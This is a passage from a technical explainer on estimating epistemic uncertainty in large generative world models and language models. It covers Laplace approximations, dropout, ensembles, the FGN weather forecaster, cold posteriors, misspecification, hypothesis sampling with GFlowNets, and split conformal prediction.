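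Treating the weights as independent can badly understate the uncertainty. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights fairly well but barely constrain their difference, so plausible models vary mainly in that difference. If each weight has a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.95, the best independent Gaussian gives each a variance of $1-0.95^2$, or about 0.1. The variance of the difference should be 3.9, but under this approximation it is about 0.2, twenty times too small.

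Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty using dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Engineers normally disable dropout after training, but in 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, so that every run uses a different subset of the units, and interpreting the spread of the results as approximate Bayesian uncertainty. This needs no extra storage, but the missing units make each prediction worse. *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model* (Chan, Molina and Metzler, 2024) reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.3 decibels for medical CT scans reconstructed by diffusion models with dropout, against 35.0 with an ensemble. The engineer also chooses the share of units to drop, so the spread partly reflects that choice.

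The Laplace approximation starts from a network that somebody has already trained. Around the final weights $\hat w$ the loss forms something like a bowl, and the method reads the uncertainty off the bowl's curvature:

$$p(w\mid D)\approx\mathcal N\big(\hat w,\;H^{-1}\big)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For a single weight with a curvature of 100, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$. With a curvature of 4, it is 0.5, because the weight can move further before the fit to the data suffers. Papamarkou and colleagues estimate that the method needs roughly a few extra passes through the data and no change to training. They point out that the posterior has many peaks, while this Gaussian describes only one. They also object that the result depends on how the network's designer happened to write down its parameters, which they consider arguably the deeper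 flaw. Both objections also apply to variational Gaussians.

A deep ensemble does reach several bowls. It averages the predictions of several copies of the network, each trained from different random starting weights. The copies are not guaranteed to land in each bowl in proportion to its posterior probability, so people often describe ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. But in the table above, the ensemble is closer to the reference than variational inference is, and Papamarkou and colleagues still call it an open question whether any scalable Bayesian method can outperform deep ensembles.

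### What a 14-billion-parameter video model would need

A video diffusion model with 14 billion weights illustrates how much memory and compute these methods need at scale. Its weights take up 28 gigabytes at two bytes each, and it needs 35 denoising steps to generate a clip.

| Representation | Numbers to store | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 14 billion | None |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 14 billion | None, if the original training used dropout |
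| Gaussian with independent weights | 28 billion | A few passes (Laplace) or a new training run (variational) |
| Ensemble of five | 70 billion | Four more training runs |
| Gaussian with full covariance | 200 billion billion | – |

The full covariance in the last row is infeasible. It has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with $1.4\times10^{10}$ weights needs about $2\times10^{20}$ entries, which would take some 390 million terabytes to store. Inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for $n$ weights, which would take 87,000 years on a machine that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second. The requirements in the other rows are ordinary for companies that train such models.

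The computation needed to use the posterior is a bigger problem than the memory needed to store it. To measure both kinds of uncertainty for one clip, a planner could draw five sets of weights, generate ten clips from each with different starting noise, and look at the variation within and between the sets. At 35 passes through the network per clip, that takes $5\times10\times35=1{,}750$ passes. Comparing 100 action sequences takes 175,000. If a pass lasts a tenth of a second, one machine needs almost five hours, and a thousand machines need 17.5 seconds. These figures cover a single round of video. Comparing 100 sequences over a rollout of 220 rounds, like the two-minute one described earlier for Cosmos 3, takes 38.5 million passes.

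These figures are high mainly because planning requires many clips, even with an ordinary model. Generating one clip for each of the 100 action sequences takes 3,500 passes, and generating ten for each takes 35,000. A planner needs several clips per sequence to estimate the odds of a successful grasp. Bayesian inference multiplies the number of passes by only five.

The planner could avoid even that factor by drawing new weights and new noise for each of the ten clips, which again takes 35,000 passes. The clips would reflect both kinds of uncertainty, but with only one clip per set of weights, nobody could tell how much of the variation is epistemic. That may not matter if the planner only has to avoid failed grasps, but an engineer deciding what data to collect needs to know.

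The planner could also reduce computation by checking fewer plans. It could rank all 100 sequences by a single clip each and run the full 1,750 passes only on the best three, for a total of 8,750 passes, a twentieth of the original number. This would still catch a top-ranked plan that looks good only because of a model error, provided that the weight samples give different predictions for it. It would discard any good plan whose single clip happened to go badly.

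The cost of training is harder to avoid than the cost of sampling. An ensemble of five models costs five times as much to train as one, and Papamarkou and colleagues observe that even industry leaders struggle to find enough chips for a single large model. But NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 at both 16 and 64 billion parameters. Four of the smaller models have as many parameters in total as the larger one, and would take about as much computation to train on the same data. A company of NVIDIA's size can therefore afford a small ensemble if it gives up the accuracy it would gain by spending the same money on a bigger model.

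Billions of parameters rule out near-exact sampling and full covariances, but not the rougher Bayesian approximations. Those who lack the resources for several complete models can instead treat just part of the network as uncertain.

### Putting the uncertainty in a small part of the network

Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, apply the Laplace approximation to only the last layer of a trained image generator and ignore correlations between that layer's weights. Their method generates an image with the original weights, then draws five new versions of the last layer and uses them to generate five more images from the same starting noise. Because the noise is the same, any differences between the images come from the weights. The CLIP network converts the images into lists of features, and the spread of these features is the uncertainty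 estimate.

They tested this on UViT and ADM, two models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. From each model they generated 12,000 images and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. They evaluated the selected images by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for a closer match. The distance was 7.89 for UViT, compared with 9.46 for a random selection, and 10.14 for ADM, compared with 11.31. BayesDiff, an earlier method that uses the same kind of last-layer posterior but measures the spread in pixels, only reduced the distance to 9.16 on UViT. Its estimates mostly reflected how cluttered the background was.

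This is good evidence that a very crude posterior can pick out bad images, though a simpler score, based on how close an image's features are to those of real photographs, did about as well. The images it picked out had visible defects. The phantom grasp from WorldOracle has no such defects, and a distance between image statistics can't show whether a model predicted the right event. The filtering also made the selection less varied, because kinds of image with higher uncertainty are removed more often.

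Restricting the posterior to the last layer saves storage but hardly any computation during sampling. A classifier can run the shared layers once and recompute only the last layer for each sampled version of the network. A diffusion model feeds its output into the next denoising step, so after one step the versions have different inputs and each needs its own run through the complete network. With five versions and 50 steps, Jazbec and colleagues needed 250 passes on top of the original 50. On ADM, using a single extra image with 25 steps kept about four fifths of the improvement with a tenth of the extra passes. In the video example, a 35-step clip plus one 18-step check takes 53 passes, or 5,300 for all 100 action sequences. But comparing two clips gives a noisy measure of disagreement, and with only one starting noise it can't show how probable an outcome is.

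Berry and colleagues build an ensemble by varying a different small part, the layer that sets which class of object an image generator draws. The five members share a pretrained denoising network and differ only in this layer, so each has 512,000 weights to train instead of 456 million. Training a member took 87% less time than training the full model. All five together processed about two thirds as many images during training as the full model did.

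To see whether the ensemble recognised its own ignorance, they limited the data for 300 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to 1, 10 or 100 images each and gave every member the full 1,300 images for each of the rest. They measured disagreement with

$$\hat I=-\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\ln\Big(\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}e^{-d_{ij}}\Big)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the squared distance between the outputs of members $i$ and $j$ at a given denoising step. If all five agree, every $d_{ij}$ is zero and so is the estimate. If they are far apart, it approaches $\ln 5\approx1.61$, the most that five members can express. On average the estimate was higher for classes with fewer images, as it should be.

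Sampling also takes little extra compute, because one member does nearly all of the denoising and the five split up only for the last of the 200 steps, where their disagreement is measured. This adds four passes instead of 800. But the picture is almost finished by the last step, which limits how much the members' images can differ. When Berry and colleagues split the members at the start, the resulting images had a structural similarity of between 0.36 and 0.51, depending on how much data the class had. When they split them three quarters of the way through, it was at least 0.92 for every class. In a world model, a late split would probably prevent one member from showing the pear in the gripper while another shows it on the table.

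Because the members share the denoising network, they also can't disagree about anything it gets wrong. The equivalent for a world model would be an ensemble of the layer that takes in the robot's actions. Such an ensemble might detect an unfamiliar movement, but its members would all model friction and contact the same way, and WorldOracle's models got objects wrong more often than anything else.

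Chan and colleagues let every weight vary. They train a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, in this case a diffusion model. Different random inputs produce different diffusion models, so one training run can supply an ensemble of any size. Ten members took 49 minutes, compared with 441 minutes for an ordinary ensemble, and the CT reconstructions were about equally good (35.2 and 35.0 decibels). In a weather-forecasting test, they added an artificial hot spot over north-eastern Canada, and the hypernetwork's estimate of epistemic uncertainty singled it out better than the estimates from the ordinary ensemble and dropout.

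Again, the saving is in training. Generating 1,000 predictions took 3.2 minutes with the hypernetwork and 3.3 with the ensemble. The models that trained in under an hour are also far smaller than one with 14 billion weights, and it isn't clear that the approach scales to that size, because the hypernetwork has to output every weight. A fully connected final layer with 100 inputs would alone have 1.4 trillion weights.

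Low-rank adapters get around this problem. An adapter keeps a large weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it to give $W+BA$. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix and a rank of 8, this adds 80,000 weights to the original 25 million, or 0.32%. At that rate, an adapter for the 14-billion-parameter model has about 45 million weights, and five separate adapters would increase the model's storage by less than 2%. Papamarkou and colleagues list Bayesian adapters among the few methods developed for language models by 2024. Berry and colleagues suggest adapters for diffusion ensembles but warn that adapters were designed for other purposes.

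An adapter posterior covers only uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning. This could be a reasonable restriction for a world model trained on millions of general videos and fine-tuned on a few thousand episodes of one robot, if most of the uncertainty is about what the fine-tuning data cover. If the base model has learned something wrong about how wet fruit behaves, all the adapters inherit the error.

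Other researchers choose which directions in weight space to sample carefully by their effect on the prediction. Moslemi, Liang and Shahbaba (2026), in *SCOPE Before You Sample*, look for the few directions that would move the boundary of a prediction region, a set of outcomes meant to contain the true one. They sample along these directions and approximate the rest with a variational Gaussian, which takes little computation. On six small tabular datasets, this took a median of 89 seconds, compared with 1,171 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with nearly the same predictive accuracy in most cases. To choose the directions, the method needs the probability density that the model assigns to each observed outcome. A diffusion model doesn't readily provide that for a video, so faster hardware alone wouldn't be enough to apply the idea to a world model.

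### A weather model that can afford an ensemble

The best evidence that ensembles are computationally feasible for a large generative forecaster comes from weather forecasting. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, which is in effect a world model without actions. FGN predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from the two most recent states, and feeds its predictions back in to forecast up to 15 days ahead. Each step produces 87 million numbers, including temperatures, winds and humidity at 13 pressure levels.

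FGN handles the two kinds of uncertainty separately. For epistemic uncertainty, the researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained four networks of about 180 million weights each from different random starts. For aleatoric uncertainty, each network takes in 32 random numbers at every step, which shift its weights:

$$w=w^{*}+\Delta\,\varepsilon$$

Here $w^{*}$ is the network's central weight setting, $\varepsilon$ is the list of random numbers, and $\Delta$ is a matrix, learned in training, that converts those numbers into changes to the weights. The learned spread represents randomness in the weather rather than uncertainty about the weights, although the method resembles variational inference.

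The loss is the continuous ranked probability score, estimated from two forecasts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the observed value $y$:

$$\tfrac12\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|-|x_1-x_2|\big)$$

If the forecasts for a place are 10 and 14 degrees and the true temperature is 12, the loss is zero. If both forecasts are 14, the loss is 2. This trains the network to spread its forecasts out, but not too far, because a wide spread increases the loss whenever both forecasts fall on the same side of the true temperature.

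A network could do well on this loss at every location separately and still produce an impossible weather map. FGN's maps are mostly coherent, and Alet and colleagues suspect this is because the same 32 numbers affect the whole globe. Their intuition is that, with so few sources of variation, the network can change the weather in neighbouring places together more easily than independently. This doesn't guarantee coherence, and some humidity maps contain a faint honeycomb pattern.

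Training took 490 TPU-days for each network, or 1,960 for all four. Forecasting takes little compute because FGN needs only one pass per time step. A set of 56 forecasts, 14 from each network, with 60 time steps per forecast, takes $56\times60=3{,}360$ passes. A diffusion model with 35 denoising steps per time step would need 117,600. Using four networks instead of one doesn't increase the number of passes, since forecasters want dozens of runs anyway and each run can come from any of the four.

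In tests on 2023 weather, FGN beat GenCast, DeepMind's earlier diffusion model, on 99.9% of combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time, by 6.5% on average. The spread of its forecasts closely matched their typical error at all forecast times, a sign of good calibration. The average of its predicted cyclone tracks was about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's was two days ahead. FGN was also eight times faster, even though it had larger networks and produced twice as many time steps.

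It is less clear how much of the 6.5% improvement over GenCast is due to the ensemble. A reduced version with a single network of GenCast's size and the same time step beat GenCast on more than 90% of the targets, by 2.7% on average. Training on multi-step rollouts raised the margin to 4%. The rest came from larger networks, shorter time steps and the ensemble together, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The results show that a four-member ensemble is computationally feasible and compatible with excellent forecasts, but the noise and the loss function may account for most of the improvement.

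During validation, the team noticed that one of the original four networks produced a number of unstable forecasts, and replaced it. A single run could have hidden this problem, and a developer who can afford only one run of a 14-billion-parameter model has no second network to compare it with.

That video model would be 78 times the size of a single FGN network and about 19 times the size of all four together. The loss may also work badly for video. It scores each location and takes a weighted average, which suits weather maps because temperature errors matter everywhere. In a video of a grasp, that average would give very little weight to the fruit.

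## Whether a distribution over weights captures what a large model does not know

Even if we could draw exact samples from the posterior over the weights of a 14-billion-parameter video model, they might all predict that a gripper will hold a pear it is about to drop. Critics argue that the prior over weights is arbitrary, that the predictions of different networks differ less as the networks grow, whether or not they have learned more, and that the posterior concentrates on a wrong model when no setting of the weights is right. Some replies to these arguments are much stronger than others.

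### Priors that nobody believes

Researchers use a Gaussian prior by default because nobody knows what an individual weight does. An individual weight doesn't have a fixed meaning, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions.

The usual Gaussian prior over a network's weights implies beliefs about its predictions, and these can be beliefs that nobody would hold before seeing data. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Florian Wenzel and colleagues drew random weights for an image classifier from such a prior. Each network favoured one small set of classes for almost every image.

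The standard reply is that enough data will overwhelm any prior. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, show this for a linearised Laplace approximation, which replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around its trained weights. The variance of the network's output for a new input is then

$$J\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N}J_n^{\top}\Lambda_nJ_n+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}J^{\top}$$

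Here $J$ measures how strongly the output depends on each weight, $J_n$ is the same measure for training example $n$, $\Lambda_n$ is the curvature of that example's loss, and $\lambda$ is the prior's precision, the inverse of its variance. Each example adds a term to the sum, so the sum grows in proportion to $N$ and the variance shrinks as $1/N$. Rosso and colleagues checked this on a network with 50 hidden units that separates two crescents of points, using 5 to 500 training examples. They varied $\lambda$ by a factor of 1,000, and all the curves approached the same $1/N$ line.

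However, the formula also implies that this reply fails for weights that the training data do not constrain. In Young's example, all the training data show dry fruit, so a weight that matters only for wet fruit would keep its prior variance of $1/\lambda$ however large $N$ becomes. With $\lambda=1$, its standard deviation is 1, and if the weight feeds directly into the log-odds of a successful grasp, the probability of success typically ranges from 27% to 73%. With $\lambda=0.001$, the standard deviation is about 32, and nearly every sampled network gives a probability close to 0 or 1.

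The prior matters most for unfamiliar inputs, where a planner most needs the uncertainty estimate. Rosso and colleagues put the prior on the network's predictions instead of its weights in some of their experiments on image classifiers. But a sensible prior over videos of wet fruit is not obviously easier to state than one over weights.

### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues are better known for a different finding. They sharpened the posterior by raising it to a power:

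$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}$$

At a temperature $T$ of 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and below 1 it is "cold", meaning more concentrated on the best-fitting weights. In the earlier example with three grasp models, the 0.8 model had a posterior probability of 0.60 after three successes in four attempts. At $T=1/2$ that probability rises to 0.73, the same as after six successes in eight attempts. On standard image and text benchmarks, cold posteriors predicted better than the ordinary one. Overcounting the data in this way should not have helped if the prior and likelihood were right and the sampling was accurate.

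For a while this looked like a serious blow to Bayesian deep learning, and the prior was an obvious suspect. Later work mostly blamed the likelihood:

- Laurence Aitchison argued in 2021 that benchmark images are curated. If an image enters the dataset only when three people agree on its label, the evidence is $p^3$ and not $p$, so a colder posterior is the correct one.
- Izmailov and colleagues, with their near-exact sampler, found little sign of the effect and attributed most of it to data augmentation, the practice of adding cropped and mirrored copies of each image.
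- Seth Nabarro and colleagues (2022) built augmentation into the likelihood properly, and the effect persisted.
- Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the usual likelihood allows for more label noise than these clean benchmarks contain. Cooling compensates for that.

These explanations are compatible, and together they make the effect much less damaging than it first seemed. They are less reassuring for a video model, which uses the denoising loss as a substitute for the likelihood. Doubling that loss has the same effect on the likelihood term as halving the temperature, and there is no agreed way to set its scale. It is also unclear how much evidence a clip provides. Counting sixteen nearly identical frames as sixteen independent observations would make the posterior far too narrow.

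### Disagreement in wider networks

Even with a good prior and likelihood, the measured uncertainty may depend on the size of the network. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins with a case where the reason is clear, an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. If four models predict 1, 0, 1 and 0 for the success of a grasp, their disagreement amounts to one bit of epistemic uncertainty. Grouping them into pairs and treating each pair's average as a single model can hide that disagreement. If each pair contains a 1 and a 0, both pairs predict 0.5 and the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero. Averaged over the three possible pairings, it is a third of a bit.

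The total uncertainty of the set has not changed, because it is the sum of the disagreement between groups and the disagreement within them. Averaging within each group moves disagreement from the first term to the second. As the groups grow, they all approach the same average prediction and the disagreement between them vanishes.

To test this, Kirsch grouped 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into sets of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. On photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on, the measured uncertainty fell as the groups grew. It also became somewhat less useful for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

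Kirsch also claims, more speculatively, that a wide network works like such a group because its layers average over many units. Ten such networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. The evidence comes from small handwritten-digit classifiers whose two hidden layers range from 64 and 32 units to 128 times that width. Each row of the table describes an ensemble of ten networks. The last column is the chance that a random picture of clothing, which was not in the training data, has higher measured uncertainty than a random digit.

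| Width | Accuracy on digits | Uncertainty, digits | Uncertainty, clothing | Clothing ranked above digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 82.4% |
| ×8 | 98.5% | 0.0182 | 0.162 | 84.2% |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 84.7% |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 84.8% |

The widest networks have learned no more about clothing than the narrowest, yet their measured uncertainty about it is less than half as high. This is good evidence that the uncertainty value does not measure ignorance on a fixed scale. If an engineer set an alarm to go off at 0.15, the average clothing picture would trigger it on the narrowest network but not on the widest.

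The ranking, though, improves slightly. Uncertainty about digits falls even faster than uncertainty about clothing, so the ratio of clothing to digit uncertainty rises from about 6 to about 11. The collapse here would not hurt a planner that only needs to rank its rollouts by uncertainty. It may do harm in other settings, since Kirsch cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection got significantly worse with similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

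Kirsch also links the collapse to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which, under suitable conditions, every random start leads to the same predictor. But width alone doesn't have to remove all disagreement. In a common version of the theory, the networks start as different random functions, and some of that difference survives training where there are no data.

### Recovering the lost disagreement

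If a wide network contains an ensemble, it might be possible to take the ensemble out again. Kirsch tried this on a single digit classifier of width 64:

1. Attach a mask to the rows and columns of each weight matrix, so that each mask selects a smaller network.
2. Train ten sets of masks, leaving the original weights alone. The training rewards low error on the digits and masks that differ from one another.
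3. Treat the ten smaller networks as an ensemble and measure their disagreement.

The disagreement came close to that of ten separately trained networks of the same width. That is striking for one network, although some disagreement is expected because the method rewards it. As a warning signal, the extracted ensemble was worse at detecting clothing than the ordinary output entropy of the wide network it came from.

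A second version needs no training. Many image classifiers average their features over the whole picture before choosing a class. Kirsch removed that step from several pretrained models, so that they made a separate prediction for each tile of the image, with up to 49 tiles in the ResNet models. He then measured how much the predictions disagreed. Rejecting the images with the most disagreement improved accuracy on the rest more than rejecting those with the highest entropy under the original model, but calibration was worse for the largest sets of tiles. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising" and says they don't prove the explanation. A video generator has no final averaging step to remove, so someone would have to invent an equivalent.

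### How uncertainty changes with data and size

Rosso and colleagues looked for regularities across many more setups. They trained residual networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with tiny pictures, and estimated uncertainty with dropout, ensembles of five and ten networks, and partial posterior sampling. In most cases the epistemic uncertainty followed a power law,

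$$\text{uncertainty}\propto N^{-\gamma}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. The $1/N$ trend of the linearised network corresponds to $\gamma=1$. Deep networks have no such common exponent. It varies with the architecture and the method, and in Rosso and colleagues' conference poster on the same work, ensembles show the fastest decrease. Many of the fits use a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of a dataset. Four points covering a factor of four in size can't establish a power law very firmly, although a toy experiment with 100 to a million examples shows a much clearer one.

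Model size had a weaker effect on measured uncertainty than Kirsch's digit classifiers might suggest. Across vision transformers, the exponent for the number of parameters was below 0.2 in magnitude. With an exponent of −0.2, a network ten times as large would have 37% less measured uncertainty.

In one informative exception, epistemic uncertainty *rose* as the training set grew. This happened with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for broad, flat regions of the loss. Rosso and colleagues suggest that flatter regions contain a wider variety of functions. Whatever the reason, an uncertainty estimate that can rise when the network sees more examples of the same task partly reflects the optimiser.

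The other exception concerns fine-tuning. Rosso and colleagues adapted Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to two question datasets and applied the Laplace approximation to its low-rank adapters. The uncertainty stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used, and they think the large pretraining dataset had already fixed it. This is evidence against fine-tuning a video model on a few thousand robot episodes and relying on a posterior over the adapter weights to show what those episodes don't cover. But they tested only one model, on text classification, where pretraining may already have covered most of what the task required. The result could be different for a robot with a new gripper, which pretraining may not have covered.

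### Language models with billions of parameters

The best evidence at scale comes from *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), which measures how much the loss falls when several language models pool their predictions. This drop measures how much the models disagree, because pooling doesn't reduce the loss if they all agree. The paper compares the drop with the models' average *reducible loss*, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds a perfect predictor's. For a calibrated model, reducible loss measures everything the model has failed to learn, including what it is too small to represent.

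The Delphi family has three separately trained models at each of eleven sizes. The table gives losses in nats per byte of text. Nobody knows the perfect predictor's loss, so the last two columns use the highest and lowest values that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider plausible. The shares for the lowest value can be calculated from their published losses.

| Parameters | Reducible loss (highest floor) | Disagreement | Share revealed (highest floor) | Share revealed (lowest floor) |
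|---|---|---|---|---|
| 447 million | 0.331 | 0.031 | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| 2.5 billion | 0.186 | 0.021 | 11.1% | 8.0% |
| 9.7 billion | 0.113 | 0.016 | 14.4% | 8.7% |

Disagreement shrinks here too, by about half over a twentyfold increase in size. But the larger models were also trained on more data and predict much better. Their reducible loss falls faster than their disagreement, so the shrinkage need not be the illusion Kirsch describes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that ensembles reveal a growing share of models' epistemic uncertainty. The growth is clear in the fourth column and slight in the fifth, so its true size depends on a number that nobody can observe.

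The low values in both columns are harder to dispute. Three networks that differ only in random initialization and data order share most of their errors.

Disagreement can still be useful for ranking passages. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the reducible loss of individual passages by comparing the models with a stronger one. Among the larger models, disagreement predicted reducible loss better than a single model's entropy. Disagreement was also higher on chess games, folk tunes and formal proofs than on ordinary web text, sometimes several times higher.

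These results are for networks trained separately from the start, which takes more compute than sharing part of the training. In experiments on small models that predict text byte by byte, with up to 170 million parameters, networks that shared the first half of their training disagreed about 63% less than separately trained ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also added pairs of adapters to a model five eighths of the way through training. These pairs disagreed only a quarter to half as much as full networks that branched at the same point, which the fitted formula puts at roughly 8% to 15% of the disagreement between independent networks. Rewarding ensemble members for disagreeing did not help, because it made each member worse by about as much as pooling gained.

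None of these studies includes a model that generates video. Kirsch's width experiment used tiny networks, and most of the experiments by Rosso and colleagues used small image classifiers. The language results reach 671 billion parameters, but only with a pair of models that share their early training. Applying any of the exponents to a world model would therefore be unwise. However, world models with the same architecture and data probably make many of the same mistakes, as the networks in these studies did.

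### When no setting of the weights is right

Bayes' rule assumes that one of the candidate models is true. If none is, statisticians call the family misspecified. With more data, the posterior then tends to concentrate on the candidate whose predictions are closest to the truth, as it did on the 0.8 model in the pear example.

Suppose a gripper holds 90% of dry fruit and 30% of wet fruit, and half the fruit is wet. A model has only one parameter, a single success rate for all fruit.

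1. After 2,400 grasps, about 1,440 have succeeded, so the posterior is centred on 0.60.
2. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/2400}=0.01$. Every plausible setting of the parameter is close to 0.60.
3. Asked about a wet pear, the model predicts 0.60 with almost no epistemic uncertainty. The true rate is 30 standard deviations away.

The usual decomposition counts nearly all of the forecast's 0.97 bits of entropy as aleatoric. A model that distinguished wet from dry fruit would have an average entropy of 0.68 bits, so about 0.30 bits of the supposed randomness is ignorance. The model is calibrated on average, like the earlier forecaster that gave every attempt 0.6. An exact posterior would still count this ignorance as randomness, and more data of the same kind would only reduce the standard deviation.

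A network with billions of weights can represent far more than a model with one parameter, but a posterior over a world model's weights usually leaves some parts of the model fixed. If the tokenizer discards the thin film of water on a pear, no setting of the weights after it can bring the film back. Every posterior sample uses the same tokenizer, and usually the same architecture and training loss. The large hidden share in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' results is consistent with this, although it also includes errors that a network could in principle avoid but that training failed to correct.

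Combining models with different architectures or tokenizers would widen the model family, but developers would have to build several systems. They can also test for misspecification directly by separating held-out recordings of wet and dry fruit and comparing each group with the forecast. This reveals the error only if they think to group the recordings by wetness.

### Putting probabilities on hypotheses

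Yoshua Bengio and colleagues prefer to assign probabilities to explanations rather than to weights. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, in which a neural network generates hypotheses about the world in proportion to their posterior probability and another component uses them to answer questions. The prior favours short hypotheses. A person can judge whether a hypothesis such as "wet fruit is harder to grip" is plausible, but cannot do the same for the value of a weight.

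Their suggested tool is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which Bengio's group introduced in 2021. For a network that writes a hypothesis $h$ word by word with probability $q(h)$, one version of the training loss is

$$\big(\log Z+\log q(h)-\log[p(D\mid h)\,p(h)]\big)^2$$

where $Z$ is a single number learned along with the network. The loss can be zero for every hypothesis only if $q(h)$ equals the posterior. Suppose that hypothesis A gives wet fruit a success rate of 0.6, the same as all fruit, and hypothesis B gives it 0.3. A is shorter, so its prior is 2/3 and B's is 1/3. The robot tries four wet pears and holds one. The likelihoods are 0.0384 and 0.1029, and multiplying by the priors gives 0.0256 and 0.0343. A perfectly trained network would therefore write A 43% of the time and B 57%, and the forecast for the next wet pear would be 0.43.

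Sampling hypotheses written as sentences avoids many of the problems with a distribution over weights. The prior has a meaning, a wider sampling network does not have to average A and B together, and an open-ended language can express hypotheses that no fixed architecture contains. But the sampler is itself a large neural network and may never generate the relevant hypothesis, in which case its answers will be too confident for the same reason as before. The method also requires calculating how probable a recorded video is given a sentence about wet fruit, which is a hard problem that listing hypotheses does not solve.

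Scientist AI was a research plan when it was proposed, and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. Some of the parts already worked at small scale. Tristan Deleu and colleagues (2022) used a GFlowNet to sample diagrams of cause and effect. With five variables there are only 29,281 possible diagrams, so they could check the GFlowNet against the exact posterior. Edward Hu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models with a similar objective to sample chains of reasoning, but neither experiment involved explaining video.

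### Uncertainty as what an experiment could remove

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* uses a framework called Bayesian modelling of experiments, in which uncertainty is epistemic if some available experiment would reduce it. An experiment can be anything that produces an observation, such as asking the user a question or looking something up. The value of an experiment is the mutual information between its result and the outcome being predicted. The usual decomposition computes the same quantity with the weights in place of the experiment's result.

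In the fruit example, a camera that can tell wet pears from dry ones would cut the average entropy from 0.97 to 0.68 bits. The camera would supply the 0.30 bits of information that the one-parameter model treated as randomness. A robot without such a camera, or any other way to tell whether a pear is wet, would have to treat those bits as random too.

The paper argues that several existing methods for language models already fit the framework, including one that selects prompt templates by mutual information and one that asks the user whichever question should reduce uncertainty most. It presents no new system, but it proposes extending the approach to several sources of uncertainty at once, and concedes that testing every combination would be infeasible. In November 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues were still measuring what language models don't know by comparing networks, and they recommended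 training larger ensembles next.

The framework addresses the complaint about arbitrary priors by using a language model to generate the likely replies to a clarifying question. Nobody then has to invent a distribution over replies to estimate the question's value. By the paper's own account, this doesn't work for matters beyond the model's knowledge. The paper also suggests that a language model can cover even unforeseen possibilities, since it gives some probability to every text. That seems too generous, because a probability above zero may still be far too small.

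Developers must also name the possible sources of uncertainty in advance, and the expected gain from checking one is calculated from the model's own probabilities. If a world model has learned that wet and dry pears are equally easy to grip, the calculated value of checking for water will be zero.

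## Conformal prediction and the problem of sets of videos or texts

A posterior over weights can't reveal a mistake that every plausible network shares. Conformal prediction compares a model's past predictions with what happened, and uses the errors to build a prediction set that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability.

### From past errors to a prediction set

Harris Papadopoulos, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced the most common version, split conformal prediction, in 2002. It needs a trained model and a calibration set of $n$ recorded cases that the model did not train on. For an error rate $\alpha$, the algorithm runs as follows.

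1. Give each recorded case a nonconformity score, a number for how badly the real outcome fits the model's prediction.
2. Sort the scores and take number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, as the threshold $q$. The brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new input, keep every possible output whose score is at most $q$.

For example, an engineer has 99 recorded grasps and scores each by the distance between the fruit's predicted and actual final positions. For 90% coverage, $(99+1)\times0.9=90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest distance. If this distance is 6 cm, the prediction set for the next grasp is a disc of radius 6 cm centred on the position that the world model predicts.

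The guarantee needs only exchangeability, which here means that the 99 recorded grasps and the new one could have come in any order. The proof takes three steps:

1. Put the new grasp's score, which nobody knows yet, together with the 99 others. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
2. The new score is at most the 90th smallest of the others exactly when its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of that is 90/100.
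3. The disc contains the fruit's real position exactly when the new score is at most the threshold, so it does so with probability 90%.

Ties can only raise the coverage. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so the guarantee holds even for a terrible one, though its discs will be large. The guarantee does not hold if the new grasp comes from a different source, such as a new policy that moves the arm differently.

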